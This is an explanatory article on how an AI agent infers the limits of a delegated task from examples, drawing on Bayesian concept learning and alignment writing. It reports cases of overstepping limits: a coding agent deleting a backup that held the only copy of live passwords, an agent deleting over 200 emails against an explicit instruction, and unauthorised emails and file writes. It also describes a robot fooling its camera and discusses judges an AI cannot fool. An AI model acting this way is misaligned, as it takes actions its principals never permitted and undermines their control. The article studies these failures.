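# How an AI Should Infer the Intended Limits of Its Task from Examples

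## What it means to infer a mandate from examples

People often tell an AI system what they want by giving it examples. A developer might train a model on responses that reviewers approved, or a user might do the first few items of a chore and hand over the rest. Examples are quick to give and need no technical language, but they show only particular cases. Inferring a mandate from examples means working out how far the permission behind those cases extends. This matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software. An agent sends messages and moves files on somebody's behalf, so if it misjudges the limit, it may take actions that person did not permit.

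A user archives three promotional emails from different shops and tells an assistant to carry on like this. (Archiving takes a message out of the inbox but keeps it.) Further down the inbox are a promotion from a fourth shop and a weekly newsletter. May the assistant archive the newsletter too? May it unsubscribe the user from the shops' mailing lists? May it delete the promotions, since nobody is likely to read them again?

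The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the AI acts, here the owner of the inbox. The *mandate* is the task the principal has given, together with the actions the principal intends to permit in carrying it out. Those actions are the mandate's *scope*, and the boundary of the scope is its *edge*. A *positive example* is a case the principal has shown to be permitted or wanted, and a *negative example* is one shown to be forbidden or unwanted. The inbox contains three positive examples and no clear negative ones. The remaining messages hardly count as negative examples, because the owner may not have reached them yet.

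A *hypothesis* is one candidate account of the scope that fits the examples seen so far. Here are four, with what each would permit next:

| Hypothesis | Archive more from the same shops | Archive a fourth shop's promotion | Archive a newsletter | Unsubscribe | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive promotions from these three shops | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Archive any promotional email | yes | yes | no | no | no |
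| Archive any bulk mail | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Keep bulk mail out of the inbox by any means | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All four hypotheses fit the three archived emails. They differ only over what the user has not yet dealt with, which could be a new kind of message, such as a newsletter, or a new action, such as deletion. If the user then archived a hundred promotions from a hundred shops, that would rule out the narrowest hypothesis and contradict none of the others, though it might well change their probabilities.

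If the user meant "archive any promotional email", an assistant that deletes promotions commits *overreach*, which is acting outside the intended scope. Several recent papers call such actions "overeager" or "out of authorization". If the user meant all bulk mail, an assistant that leaves the newsletters alone or asks about each one commits *underreach*, which is failing to do, or needlessly asking about, something the user intended to permit.

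These definitions assume that there is a fact about what the principal intended, but sometimes there may not be one. Someone who archives three promotional emails may never have thought about unsubscribing. The nearest substitute is what the principal would have said if asked. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) uses roughly this standard when it describes agents going beyond what users "would have authorized".

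### Capability, technical permission and intended permission

An assistant connected to a mail account is usually capable of deleting messages. It has technical permission to do so if the user granted it enough access when connecting the account for the mail server to accept the command. It has intended permission if the user meant for it to delete messages. Only intended permission determines the scope of the mandate.

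The distinction between what an agent can do and what it is permitted to do is easy to lose because older software hardly needed it. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that conventional systems set boundaries in their design, through roles and access policies that allow or block each operation. An agent built on a large language model receives much of its authority in ordinary language, which is ambiguous and depends on context. A user who gives an assistant access to a mailbox to tidy it may well have also given it the technical ability to empty it. When Zhang and colleagues built a test environment for agents, they deliberately left unauthorised actions technically possible, because being able to delete files does not imply permission to delete them.

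Coding agents provide a sharper case, because they often run with broad access to a developer's machine. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, observe that users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it. In one of their scenarios the user casually asks for a tidy-up of a folder with five files in it. Two are junk and two belong to the project. The fifth is an old backup holding the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The agent Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. It completed the task, in the sense that the junk was gone, and nothing was wrong with its ability to use a computer. Qu and colleagues therefore treat the failure as one of authorisation, and they define it formally. An operation $op$ is overeager when

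$$op \notin A \;\wedge\; \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \;\vee\; \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right).$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and $\Sigma$ is the state of the computer. The formula covers operations outside $A$ that either change something or read from a sensitive location on a predefined list, such as the folder where a machine keeps its login keys. Considering a deletion without carrying it out does not count. The formula does not include technical permission. The hard part is determining $A$, which the researchers can specify for their own scenarios but an agent at work has to guess.

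The clause about reading also matters for an inbox. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's stated goals. Some were *action overreach*, such as calling the airport when nobody had asked for a call, and others were *data overreach*, such as looking through the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. An assistant that searched old receipts to find out which shops the user still buys from would also be committing data overreach, even if it then archived the right emails.

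In one widely reported accident, an AI agent had the capability and the technical permission to delete a user's emails, but not the intended permission. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her main inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that the full inbox was too large for the safeguards Yue had put in the prompt, and mentions "compaction effects". Compaction condenses earlier material when a conversation outgrows what the model can hold, and an instruction can be lost in the process. The agent broke a limit that Yue had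 stated outright, so this was not a failure to infer one from examples. The owner of the inbox with three archived promotions never stated a limit, so the agent has to infer it.

### How examples reach an AI

Developers use *training data* to shape a model before any particular user gives it a task. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine training a system to put food in a room. The trainers set objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings from food as good, or a person presses a reward button whenever food is present. They write that such data "suggest, but do not precisely specify" the goal. An object that weighed as much as a sandwich, and looked like one to the camera and the person, would get the same label or reward as a real sandwich. Similarly, if the people in a mail assistant's training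 data mostly archived promotions, and also mostly archived whatever they had not opened in a month, the data would fit either rule. None of the data would come from the user whose inbox the assistant is about to tidy, yet the assistant would apply whatever rule it had learned from other people's habits.

*Demonstrations given with a task*, such as the three archived promotions, are far more relevant than anything in the training data because the principal produced them for this job. But there are usually few of them, most are positive, and the principal doesn't state the reason behind each one.

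Software that learns to handle mail this way is more than thirty years old. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) built a "mail clerk" that watched its user and stored each situation with the action the user took. It described a message by features such as the sender, the words in the subject line and whether the user had replied. When a new message arrived, the program found the most similar stored cases, typically five, and predicted the action best supported by the closest ones. It also computed a confidence level based on how clearly the nearby cases supported that action over others and how many of the five were close enough to count.

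In the inbox example, every stored case has the same action, so the calculation's factor for rival actions takes its maximum value of 1. Three of the five places are filled, which gives a confidence of 3/5, or 0.6. After two more archived promotions, confidence is 1 for any new message within the program's distance limit, including a newsletter that looks enough like an advertisement. Positive examples alone therefore raise confidence to its maximum without teaching the program where archiving should stop. The program's design did limit its actions, however. It could never have started deleting promotions on its own, because it chose only among actions in its stored cases. A present-day agent lacks that protection because it can put together actions that nobody has demonstrated to it.

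Maes and Kozierok also let users teach by hypothetical example. The user made up a message with every field blank except the sender and dragged it into a folder, and the program treated the blank fields as wildcards. This let the user show the program which features did not matter. When the example is a real email, all the fields are filled in, and the program has to guess which of them the user was responding to.

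*The record of earlier requests and approvals* builds up through ordinary use. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that an agent could treat a user's accumulated approvals and interventions as examples and infer its permitted boundaries from them, without the user declaring those boundaries in advance. This source is more likely than the others to contain negative examples, because people do refuse things. For instance, the mail clerk could report what it had done automatically, and the user could tell it not to repeat a particular action.

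A record does not show how long an approval lasts or how widely it applies. A user who agreed to the deletion of one expired voucher has not obviously agreed to the deletion of vouchers in general. Yue's agent had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox before it started on the real one. Silence is even harder to interpret, because a user who did not object may not have noticed. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated 23 kinds of agent failure, and they tended to expect the kinds they judged more serious to be harder to spot (a rank correlation of −0.61). An agent that counted every unchallenged action as approved would learn partly from cases where it overstepped and nobody noticed.

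### What each error costs

An assistant that did nothing would never overreach, but it would be useless, and stopping sometimes does real damage. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to secure a rental flat. The assistant makes the payment and hands document collection over to the letting agency's own agent. Authorisation fails at that handover, so the system logs the event and halts. By current authorisation standards this is a security success, but the user has no flat and forfeits the holding deposit.

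Developers also do not want an assistant that waits to be told everything. A *model spec*, also called a constitution, is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. In explaining its Model Spec, OpenAI says it expects models working as agents to fill in the details of underspecified instructions while carefully controlling their side effects. The user said to carry on, so an assistant that asked about each promotion in turn would be failing to fill in those details.

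Mittal and colleagues offer some evidence of how users see the two errors. They collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 reported failures in them. Acting on work outside the task made up 7.5% of these failures, taking consequential steps without asking 4.2%, and needless asking 1.2%. These shares do not measure how often each failure happens. People post about what upsets them, and the ranking on Reddit bore no relation to how often the 73 surveyed users had met each failure. The severity ratings are more informative. On a scale from 1 to 5, needless asking averaged 1.93 and bypassing a security control averaged 4.24. But each rating is for a single incident, and the work of supervising an agent accumulates. One Reddit user, in the researchers' paraphrase, complained of having to "babysit" an agent so closely that the job took several times longer than doing it alone.

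Overreach matters even when it causes no damage. Zhang and colleagues describe a user, Emily, who asks an agent which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns its list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily checks and finds that the threads were unimportant and the emails were promotions, so she has lost nothing. Zhang and colleagues argue that the agent has still failed her, because staying within the assigned scope is a basic duty of anyone who acts for another, a principle they take from agency law. Such an act weakens the user's control and trust, and at work the user may have to answer for what the agent did. Emily also had to go through the mailbox herself to learn that the deletions were harmless, which is the work she was trying to hand over. An evaluation that measured only harm would pass this agent, yet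 in the researchers' tests, agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of runs.

Users seem to regret it when an agent acts without their approval, even if they accept the result. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, which they found when 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The students reacted most strongly when the agent emailed a professor without showing them the email first. All 20 raised this, and their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.85 or less on every other task. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still thought it should have paused for a review, so even an explicit instruction can cover more than the user meant to permit. Some of the discomfort may have been with the email itself, since this task also had the lowest success rating,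 3.70. A scheduling task gives clearer evidence because the students rated its results highly, at 4.30, yet 8 of the 20 were surprised that the agent had written a file to their folder without telling them.

So an assistant has to keep its scope narrow without asking its principal too many questions. In their 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues treated these as two separate research tasks. The first is to learn a *conservative concept*, a boundary that includes the positive examples and cases much like them but excludes strange ones. The second is to notice when the training data leave a case undecided, and to consult a person only then. They also suggested linking the two, since the conservative concept could be the set of cases that are unambiguously positive. If the assistant applies that rule strictly to the four hypotheses about the inbox, it can archive further promotions from the same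 three shops but must ask before doing anything else, because this is the only action on which all four agree. Most users would find that exasperating. If the assistant rejects the narrowest hypothesis as far-fetched, it can also archive the fourth shop's promotion, so its scope depends heavily on which hypotheses it has reason to take seriously.

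## What the selection of examples says about the boundary

If the user had wanted all bulk mail archived, newsletters and charity appeals would also have been candidates, and it would be something of a coincidence that the user picked three promotions. Psychologists call this a *suspicious coincidence*, and each further promotion makes it more suspicious. There is no such coincidence if the user wanted only promotions archived, so an assistant has a reason to take that hypothesis more seriously, even though both fit all the examples. How good a reason it is depends on how the user chose those messages.

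### Putting a number on the coincidence

Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), worked through the reasoning with a *number game*. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100 according to a hidden rule. The player sees a few numbers that the program accepts and judges which others it would accept. Tenenbaum's model of the player, a form of *Bayesian concept learning*, goes through four steps:

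1. The learner lists its hypotheses. Each is a set $h$ of cases, such as the even numbers or the powers of two.
2. It gives each hypothesis a *prior* probability $P(h)$, which is how plausible the hypothesis was before any examples arrived.
3. It works out the *likelihood* $P(X \mid h)$, the probability of getting the examples $X$ if $h$ were the true set. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the *posterior* probability $P(h \mid X)$.
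4. To judge a new case $y$, it adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain $y$.

In symbols, the posterior is

$$P(h \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(X \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

and the probability that $y$ belongs to the true set is

$$\sum_{h} 1_h(y)\,P(h \mid X),$$

where $1_h(y)$ is 1 if $h$ contains $y$ and 0 if it doesn't.

The suspicious coincidence comes in through the likelihood. Suppose somebody draws each example at random from the true set, with every member equally likely and each draw independent of the others. If the set has $|h|$ members, the chance of drawing any particular one is $1/|h|$. The chance of a particular series of $n$ draws is therefore

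$$P(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

if $h$ contains all the examples, and zero if it doesn't. This is the *size principle*. When two sets both contain all the examples, the likelihoods favour the smaller one by the ratio of their sizes raised to the power $n$.

Suppose the program accepts 2, 16 and 4. There are 7 powers of two (counting 1) and 50 even numbers up to 100, so the examples favour powers of two over even numbers by $(50/7)^3$, or about 364 to 1. With the 2 alone, the odds would be about 7 to 1.

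For the inbox, suppose the three shops have sent 200 promotions, all shops together have sent 1,000, and there are 5,000 pieces of bulk mail in total. If the three hypotheses start out equally probable, their probabilities change as follows:

| Examples so far | These three shops' promotions (200) | Any promotion (1,000) | Any bulk mail (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 80.6% | 16.1% | 3.2% |
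| 2 | 96.0% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.006% |

The same arithmetic applies to actions. A user who wants bulk mail out of the inbox by any means permits archiving, unsubscribing and deleting, which allows 15,000 combinations of message and action, compared with 5,000 for archiving alone. If all three examples show archiving, they favour "archive any bulk mail" over the broader permission by $3^3$, or 27 to 1.

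After three examples, then, the assistant should put the chance that it may archive a fourth shop's promotion below 1%. Most people would find that absurd, and the equal priors are the cause. The assistant could name those three shops only because it had already seen which ones the user picked. If the promotions come in equal numbers from 15 shops, there are 455 possible trios, and before the examples arrived the assistant had no reason to favor any of them. If it gives a third of its prior probability to the idea that the user has some trio of shops in mind, it must split that third evenly among all 455. The probabilities are then 78% for any promotion, 21% for these three shops and 0.6% for any bulk mail. Tenenbaum set priors in a similar way across 5,083 hypotheses, giving one share to mathematical rules as a group and the rest to ranges of consecutive numbers.

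The size principle could not work without priors of this kind. The smallest set containing the three archived emails consists of those three alone, and its likelihood is about 296,000 times that of the 200 promotions. An assistant that considered only likelihood would conclude that the user wanted no other emails archived. It has to treat sets fitted exactly to the examples as implausible from the start, just as people playing the number game ignore "all powers of two except 32".

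Set size also helps much less when the rival sets are nearly equal. Suppose the question is whether "promotions" includes 50 order confirmations with a discount code at the bottom. Three ordinary promotions favour the set of 1,000 over the set of 1,050 by only 1.16 to 1, and it would take 95 of them to reach 100 to 1. Tenenbaum found the same contrast between tasks. People settled on a mathematical rule after a few numbers, but when the hypotheses were overlapping rectangles, getting close to the smallest one took about 50 examples. So a handful of archived emails may settle whether the user meant promotions or all bulk mail, but provide almost no evidence of where promotions end.

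People seem to generalise roughly like this. When Tenenbaum showed eight people the number 16, they spread their guesses widely, but after 16, 8, 2 and 64 they accepted powers of two and almost nothing else. The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 74% without the size principle. A version that always chose the smallest set, instead of averaging over the hypotheses, accounted for only 47% because it generalised far too little after a single example. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) extended the theory to adults and children learning new words. In Spencer, Perone and colleagues' account of the result, people who saw one Dalmatian called a "fep" applied the word to all kinds of dogs, while people who saw three applied it only to Dalmatians.

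How far people rely on set size is uncertain, though. Spencer and colleagues found that the Dalmatian effect did not hold when the examples appeared one after another, as they do when someone archives emails, instead of together. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, fitted several versions of the model to a much larger set of number-game judgments, from 255 sets of examples. Removing the size principle hardly worsened the match with people. The average divergence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.33 without it and 0.30 for the best version with it. Averaging over hypotheses mattered far more to the match.

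### How the user came to choose them

All of this assumed that somebody drew the examples at random from the true set, which researchers call *strong sampling*. Under *weak sampling*, a process unrelated to the set produces the cases, and somebody then labels each one as in or out. The probability that these three messages turned up is then the same whatever the user intends, and every hypothesis that contains them predicts the same three labels, so the likelihoods are equal. Examples can still eliminate a hypothesis that they contradict, but they don't change the relative probabilities of the hypotheses that remain. If the three inbox hypotheses started with equal priors, each would stay at one third after three promotions from these shops, or after three hundred. The probability that a fourth shop's promotion belongs in the set, which two of the three hypotheses imply, would stay at two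 thirds.

Now suppose the user just dealt with the first three messages on the screen, which were promotions because shops send their offers overnight. Order of arrival determined the examples. An assistant that assumed strong sampling and equal priors would be 99% sure of the narrowest hypothesis because of a coincidence in delivery times, and would probably underreach. The opposite mistake, assuming weak sampling when the user chose the examples deliberately, risks overreach. If the user had searched the whole mailbox for those three shops by name, an assistant that made this mistake might well archive a fourth shop's mail.

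One advantage of weak sampling is that it can produce negative examples. If the next message down was a newsletter, and the user opened it and decided to keep it, the assistant can rule out "any bulk mail". But it would need to know that the user chose to keep the newsletter and didn't just stop working before deciding. A log of what the user searched for, opened and scrolled past would help the assistant tell the difference, so it would be more useful than a bare list of archived messages.

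Real examples often fall somewhere between the two kinds of sampling. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (2012), suppose that each example is strongly sampled with probability $\theta$ and weakly sampled otherwise. If there are $N$ possible cases in all, an example inside $h$ then has the likelihood

$$\frac{1-\theta}{N} + \frac{\theta}{|h|}.$$

Setting $\theta$ to one half, which means half-trusting the examples, changes the odds surprisingly little. In a mailbox of 10,000 messages, it lowers the odds favoring the narrowest set over all promotions from 125:1 to about 100:1.

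Navarro and colleagues also suggest a rougher correction for examples that are similar because they share a source. They imagine someone in Australia judging how strong beer is from four local beers, two of them the same brand, all at about 4.5% alcohol. Four independent draws would be good evidence that beer is never much stronger, but these are hardly independent, so a Belgian beer at 8.5% should not be very surprising. Their correction counts $n$ such examples as only $\theta n$. With $\theta$ at one half, the odds in the inbox example fall to about 11 to 1. Three promotions that arrived on the same morning for the same seasonal sale may provide little more evidence than one, which would put the assistant back at 81%, in the second row of the table.

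In two experiments, Navarro and colleagues found that most people generalised as if they assumed a mixture of strong and weak sampling, but the proportions varied widely from person to person. A user and an assistant could therefore draw different conclusions from the same three emails even if both calculated correctly.

### When the user is teaching

A user may also pick examples in order to inform the assistant, and this supports stronger conclusions than random drawing does. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe the situation with two equations, one for a teacher who chooses data $d$ and one for a learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help:

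$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}, \qquad P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h).$$

The teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe the truth, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. Each equation depends on the other, so the solution is the point where alternating between them changes nothing.

For example, a mailbox holds one promotion and one newsletter, and the user means either "archive promotions" or "archive both", with equal prior probability. The user archives the promotion.

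- Under weak sampling, the learner has no reason to prefer either hypothesis, and "promotions" stays at 1/2.
- Under strong sampling it rises to 2/3, because a user who meant both would have picked the promotion only half the time.
- A teacher who meant both would realise that showing the promotion leaves the learner only 1/3 confident of the right answer, while showing the newsletter would settle the matter. With $\alpha$ at 1, this teacher picks the newsletter three times out of four. A learner who knows this puts "promotions" at 4/5.

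Further rounds raise the probability to 6/7, then 8/9, approaching certainty. A user who was trying to teach and wanted newsletters archived would have archived one.

To test the model, Shafto and colleagues had 73 students play a game about rectangles on a board. The students who acted as teachers mostly put their positive examples in the corners of the rectangle, and almost all their negative examples just outside its edge. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the positive points near the corners, but students who had picked for themselves which points to ask about did not. Somebody handing over an inbox can show the limits of the task better by archiving the least obvious message the assistant may archive, and pointing out the forbidden one it is most likely to archive by mistake, than by archiving three similar promotions.

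An assistant that wrongly thinks it is being taught will read too much into what the user left out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) found something like this with preschool children and a toy. Children who watched a knowledgeable adult demonstrate one of the toy's functions discovered fewer of its other functions than children who saw an apparently accidental demonstration. A user who archives three emails and only then decides to hand the job over did not choose those emails to teach. By contrast, the made-up messages that users of the 1993 mail clerk could drag into a folder were clearly meant as lessons, and the program could safely have treated them that way.

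People generalise more narrowly from examples when a teacher picks them, but the effect is smaller than early results suggested. Xu and Tenenbaum found it in an experiment where people saw three examples of a new word, all from the same narrow category. Either a teacher picked all three, or the learner saw one and picked the other two. Lewis and Frank repeated the experiment five times in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), and the difference was statistically significant in two. Pooling these with the original studies, they estimated an effect of 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of the 1.49 first reported for adults. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, likewise found that people followed the size principle more often when told that sampling was strong, but not consistently. So even when a user picks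 examples carefully, another person may not infer the limit the user intended.

### What language models do with a few examples

A language model has no explicit list of hypotheses and nobody tells it to apply the size principle, so we need experiments to find out whether it behaves as if it applies the principle. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 146 sets of numbers from the number game and 181 sets of cities. A set such as Austin, Dallas and Houston fits both "cities in Texas" and "cities in the United States". For each set, the models had to say whether a program that had produced these examples would also produce another number or city. The study then measured how well their answers matched the smallest hypothesis that fitted the examples, and whether the match improved as the number of examples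 grew from one to four.

When the models got only the question, their answers matched people's poorly, and the match mostly did not improve. Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85% of the number questions, while people answered yes to 24%. GPT-4o said yes to 34%, and GPT-3.5 erred in the other direction, with only 4%. If these answers had set the limits of a task, Llama-3-8B would often have overreached and GPT-3.5 would have done very little.

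GPT-4o could identify the properties of individual numbers almost perfectly, but it seems not to have used them when answering. When the prompt listed each number's properties (64 is even, a perfect square, a power of two and so on), GPT-4o answered yes to 25% of the questions, and its preference for the smallest set came close to people's. Showing it worked examples of reasoning about such properties also strengthened that preference. These aids were less reliable for the weaker models. With the properties listed, Gemma-2-9B's yes answers rose from 42% to 68%. A developer could try the same approach with a mail assistant by listing the sender, type and date of each archived message before asking what to do with the next one.

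These models are now old, and slightly newer ones have had different problems. Bazigaran and Sohn gave the number game to o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Given a single example, such as 43, it mostly accepted only that number, whereas people guessed both nearby numbers and simple rules. The version of the Bayesian model that best matched o1-mini ignored priors and chose the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. For a single example, that is the smallest range containing it, which for 43 is 43 alone, so such a learner would not generalize beyond it. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the full Bayesian model as people were.

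*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models, released up to April 2026, on 258 psychology experiments. Larger and newer models matched people better, but on the text experiments even the best accounted for only 59% of the variation in people's average answers. Bazigaran and Sohn, for example, found that o1-mini preferred rules to ranges more strongly than people did, and such a preference could lead to overreach. Suppose a program produces 15, 39 and 35. A model that settles on "odd numbers", a sensible rule with 50 members, will also accept 41 and may be generalising too broadly. The range from 15 to 39 excludes 41 and has only 25 members, so the size principle favours it by 8 to 1 before priors are taken into account.

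Coming up with good hypotheses is harder than choosing among them. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave models an invented classification of creatures with some facts missing, plus observations that the missing facts would explain. The strongest models tested, GPT-5.4 and o3, explained all the observations almost every time in the simplest worlds. They found the simplest explanation noticeably less often, and the gap persisted in more complicated worlds. A common error across all the models was offering an observation as its own explanation. An AI would make a similar error if it was shown three archived emails as examples and concluded that the user wanted only those three archived.

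Part of the reason may be that language models do not search through a list. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave small open models four members of a category, such as birds or sports, and measured how the earlier words changed the model's internal representation of the last one. They could predict much of that change by averaging the representations of the four words and applying one transformation, the same for every category. The transformation boosts features that usually matter when things appear together in a list, such as being a bird, rather than features such as having a vowel as the second letter.

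Lepori and colleagues tested familiar categories, and a shortcut like this should work well for those, including "promotions". It might work badly for a rule that a user has invented for one mailbox. The order of the examples also considerably changed the models' representations, whereas it makes no difference in the Bayesian calculation.

### Hypotheses that are not on the list

Whether a learner calculates explicitly or takes a shortcut, it can favour only hypotheses it can represent. Lepori and colleagues point out that Bayesian accounts generally leave open where these hypotheses come from. Researchers list them by hand or design rules to generate them for the task at hand. Padmanabhan and colleagues, in effect, supplied the hypotheses through their prompt, but nobody does this for an assistant working in someone's inbox.

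Suppose the user archived the three promotions because the sales had ended. None of the four hypotheses about the inbox involves expiry dates, and all four permit archiving another promotion from the same shops. Even an assistant that acted only when all four permitted it would therefore archive a voucher the user was planning to use that weekend. The assistant could not detect the missing hypothesis from the probabilities, because they add up to 1 whether or not the list includes the true scope.

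## Staying inside a boundary that cannot be identified

An assistant whose list of hypotheses may leave out the true scope can still try to stay well inside it by acting only in cases much like the ones the user has shown it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2016 agenda, illustrates this with numbers in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. Someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a set, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it also admits −1 and 9 to the power of 999. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" admits nothing strange, but it can't be used to find new members. A conservative concept lies between these two rules. It could be the odd numbers from 3 to 19, or the primes from 3 to 19, which is a slightly narrower and more complicated rule.

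### The burrito problem

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. Its trainers show it five burritos and five other objects. None of the other objects is a poisoned burrito, so the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude poisoned burritos. The trainers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the AI might then avoid botulinum and still use ricin. If they add a ricin example too, the AI might still use radioactive iodine. This approach works only if the trainers think of every poison in advance.

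A conservative learner looks for a fairly simple concept that covers the five burritos and as little else as possible. Because none of the five contains any kind of poison, a concept that stays close to them should exclude even poisons that nobody thought of. It must still be broad enough to allow a sixth burrito whose molecules are arranged differently. Similarly, if a user archives three promotions as examples, a conservative assistant wouldn't forward promotions to a stranger, even though the user never prohibited it, because forwarding is unlike anything in the examples.

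An ordinary two-class classifier, by contrast, divides all possible inputs between two classes. Its training penalises mistakes on the examples and, usually, complicated boundaries. A simple boundary between five burritos and five other objects leaves a vast range of things on the burrito side that resemble none of the ten. Raising the penalty for false positives, perhaps to 100 times that for false negatives, as commenters on the Arbital article suggested, can't penalise the classifier for accepting a poisoned burrito that is missing from the training data. Adding a third class called "unknown" doesn't help much either, because unknown things have nothing in common for the classifier to learn.

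The task of labelling familiar cases and declining to label the rest is known as *open-category classification*. One possible approach is to add a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{errors on the examples} + \text{complexity of the boundary} + \text{volume accepted}$$

The complexity term penalises memorising the examples, and the volume term penalises accepting everything a simple rule covers. If more examples appear just outside the boundary, the errors from excluding them eventually outweigh the volume added by including them, and the boundary expands.

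The volume is easy to calculate for a rule about a few yes-or-no features. With ten features there are 1,024 possible kinds of message. The rule "promotional" accepts 512 of them, and adding three conditions cuts this to 64. For images or free text there are far too many possible inputs to count, and random samples are nearly all noise. The volume also depends on which features are used, and a classifier with no feature for expiry dates can't distinguish an expired voucher from a valid one.

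The concept also has to describe burritos and not pictures of burritos, since a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical on camera. Yudkowsky therefore wants the boundary drawn around the causes of the sensor data. In one second-hand account, researchers trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot, and then to put the block there. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared on camera to be inside. Adding data about the positions of the robot's joints apparently fixed this. A mail assistant could similarly mistake a bank's fraud warning for an advertisement if it was laid out like one.

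In their agenda, Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that sees 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and must then make screwdrivers. If it looks for the cheapest object that its classifier accepts, it may produce an extremely small one. A classifier needs training examples that represent the cases it will meet, but a system searching for the best-scoring object tends to find cases that the examples did not represent. Training the system to make objects indistinguishable from the examples may be too strict, because it might be able to detect a slightly wrong shade of paint without being able to mix the right one. Taylor and colleagues were not sure that "conservative concept" has a single clear definition. It must be neither the smallest nor the simplest concept that fits the examples, which leaves many candidates.

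Yudkowsky applies the same idea to methods. Even if a conservative planner could build the burrito with microscopic machines, it would buy ingredients and cook them, or at least flag the unusual step for the user to check. He cautions that a powerful enough search might find a dangerous object inside even a narrow concept, so the concept would have to be free of loopholes.

### Whether conservatism has to be built in

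Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that developers needed to work on conservative concepts separately. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, he distinguished two situations. In the first, developers have some labelled burritos and hope that the AI extends the concept as they intended, which Christiano thought was hopeless. In the second, they have a process that could tell whether something is a burrito given enough time, and they only need the AI to avoid mistakes. They can then reward the AI based on the results of this process. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the AI can learn it and earn high rewards by making things that fit it, so nobody has to design the AI to be conservative.

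This requires a judge that the AI can't fool. Christiano thought it might be enough for the judge to be modestly more powerful than the AI. If the judge checked only 1% of the AI's work, it could use perhaps 50 times as many resources on each check as the AI used on the work being checked. It could also evaluate the steps of a plan before the AI took them, and inspect the AI's internal computation.

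Yudkowsky replied that generalising narrowly from sample burritos seemed much simpler than defining an ideal test, which would have to cover every poison that people could detect given enough computing power. He was also not convinced that ordinary learning would turn out conservative. Suppose the negative examples are stale burritos and the positive ones are fresh. An AI that maximises its confidence that something is a burrito might make an object less stale than any real burrito. It might even find an object whose odd appearance makes people certain that it is a burrito. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI which considered enough hypotheses might become conservative without special effort, but he worried that nobody would find out until the stakes were high.

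Much of this depends on how good the judge is. The user is a good judge for an inbox, since most people can tell at a glance whether they want a message archived. If the user could check a sample of the assistant's choices before they took effect, Christiano's second situation would be a fair description. But people hand over an inbox because they don't want to look at the messages, and an assistant with only three examples and no one to check with is in the situation he thought was hopeless.

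### Why positive examples cannot settle the boundary

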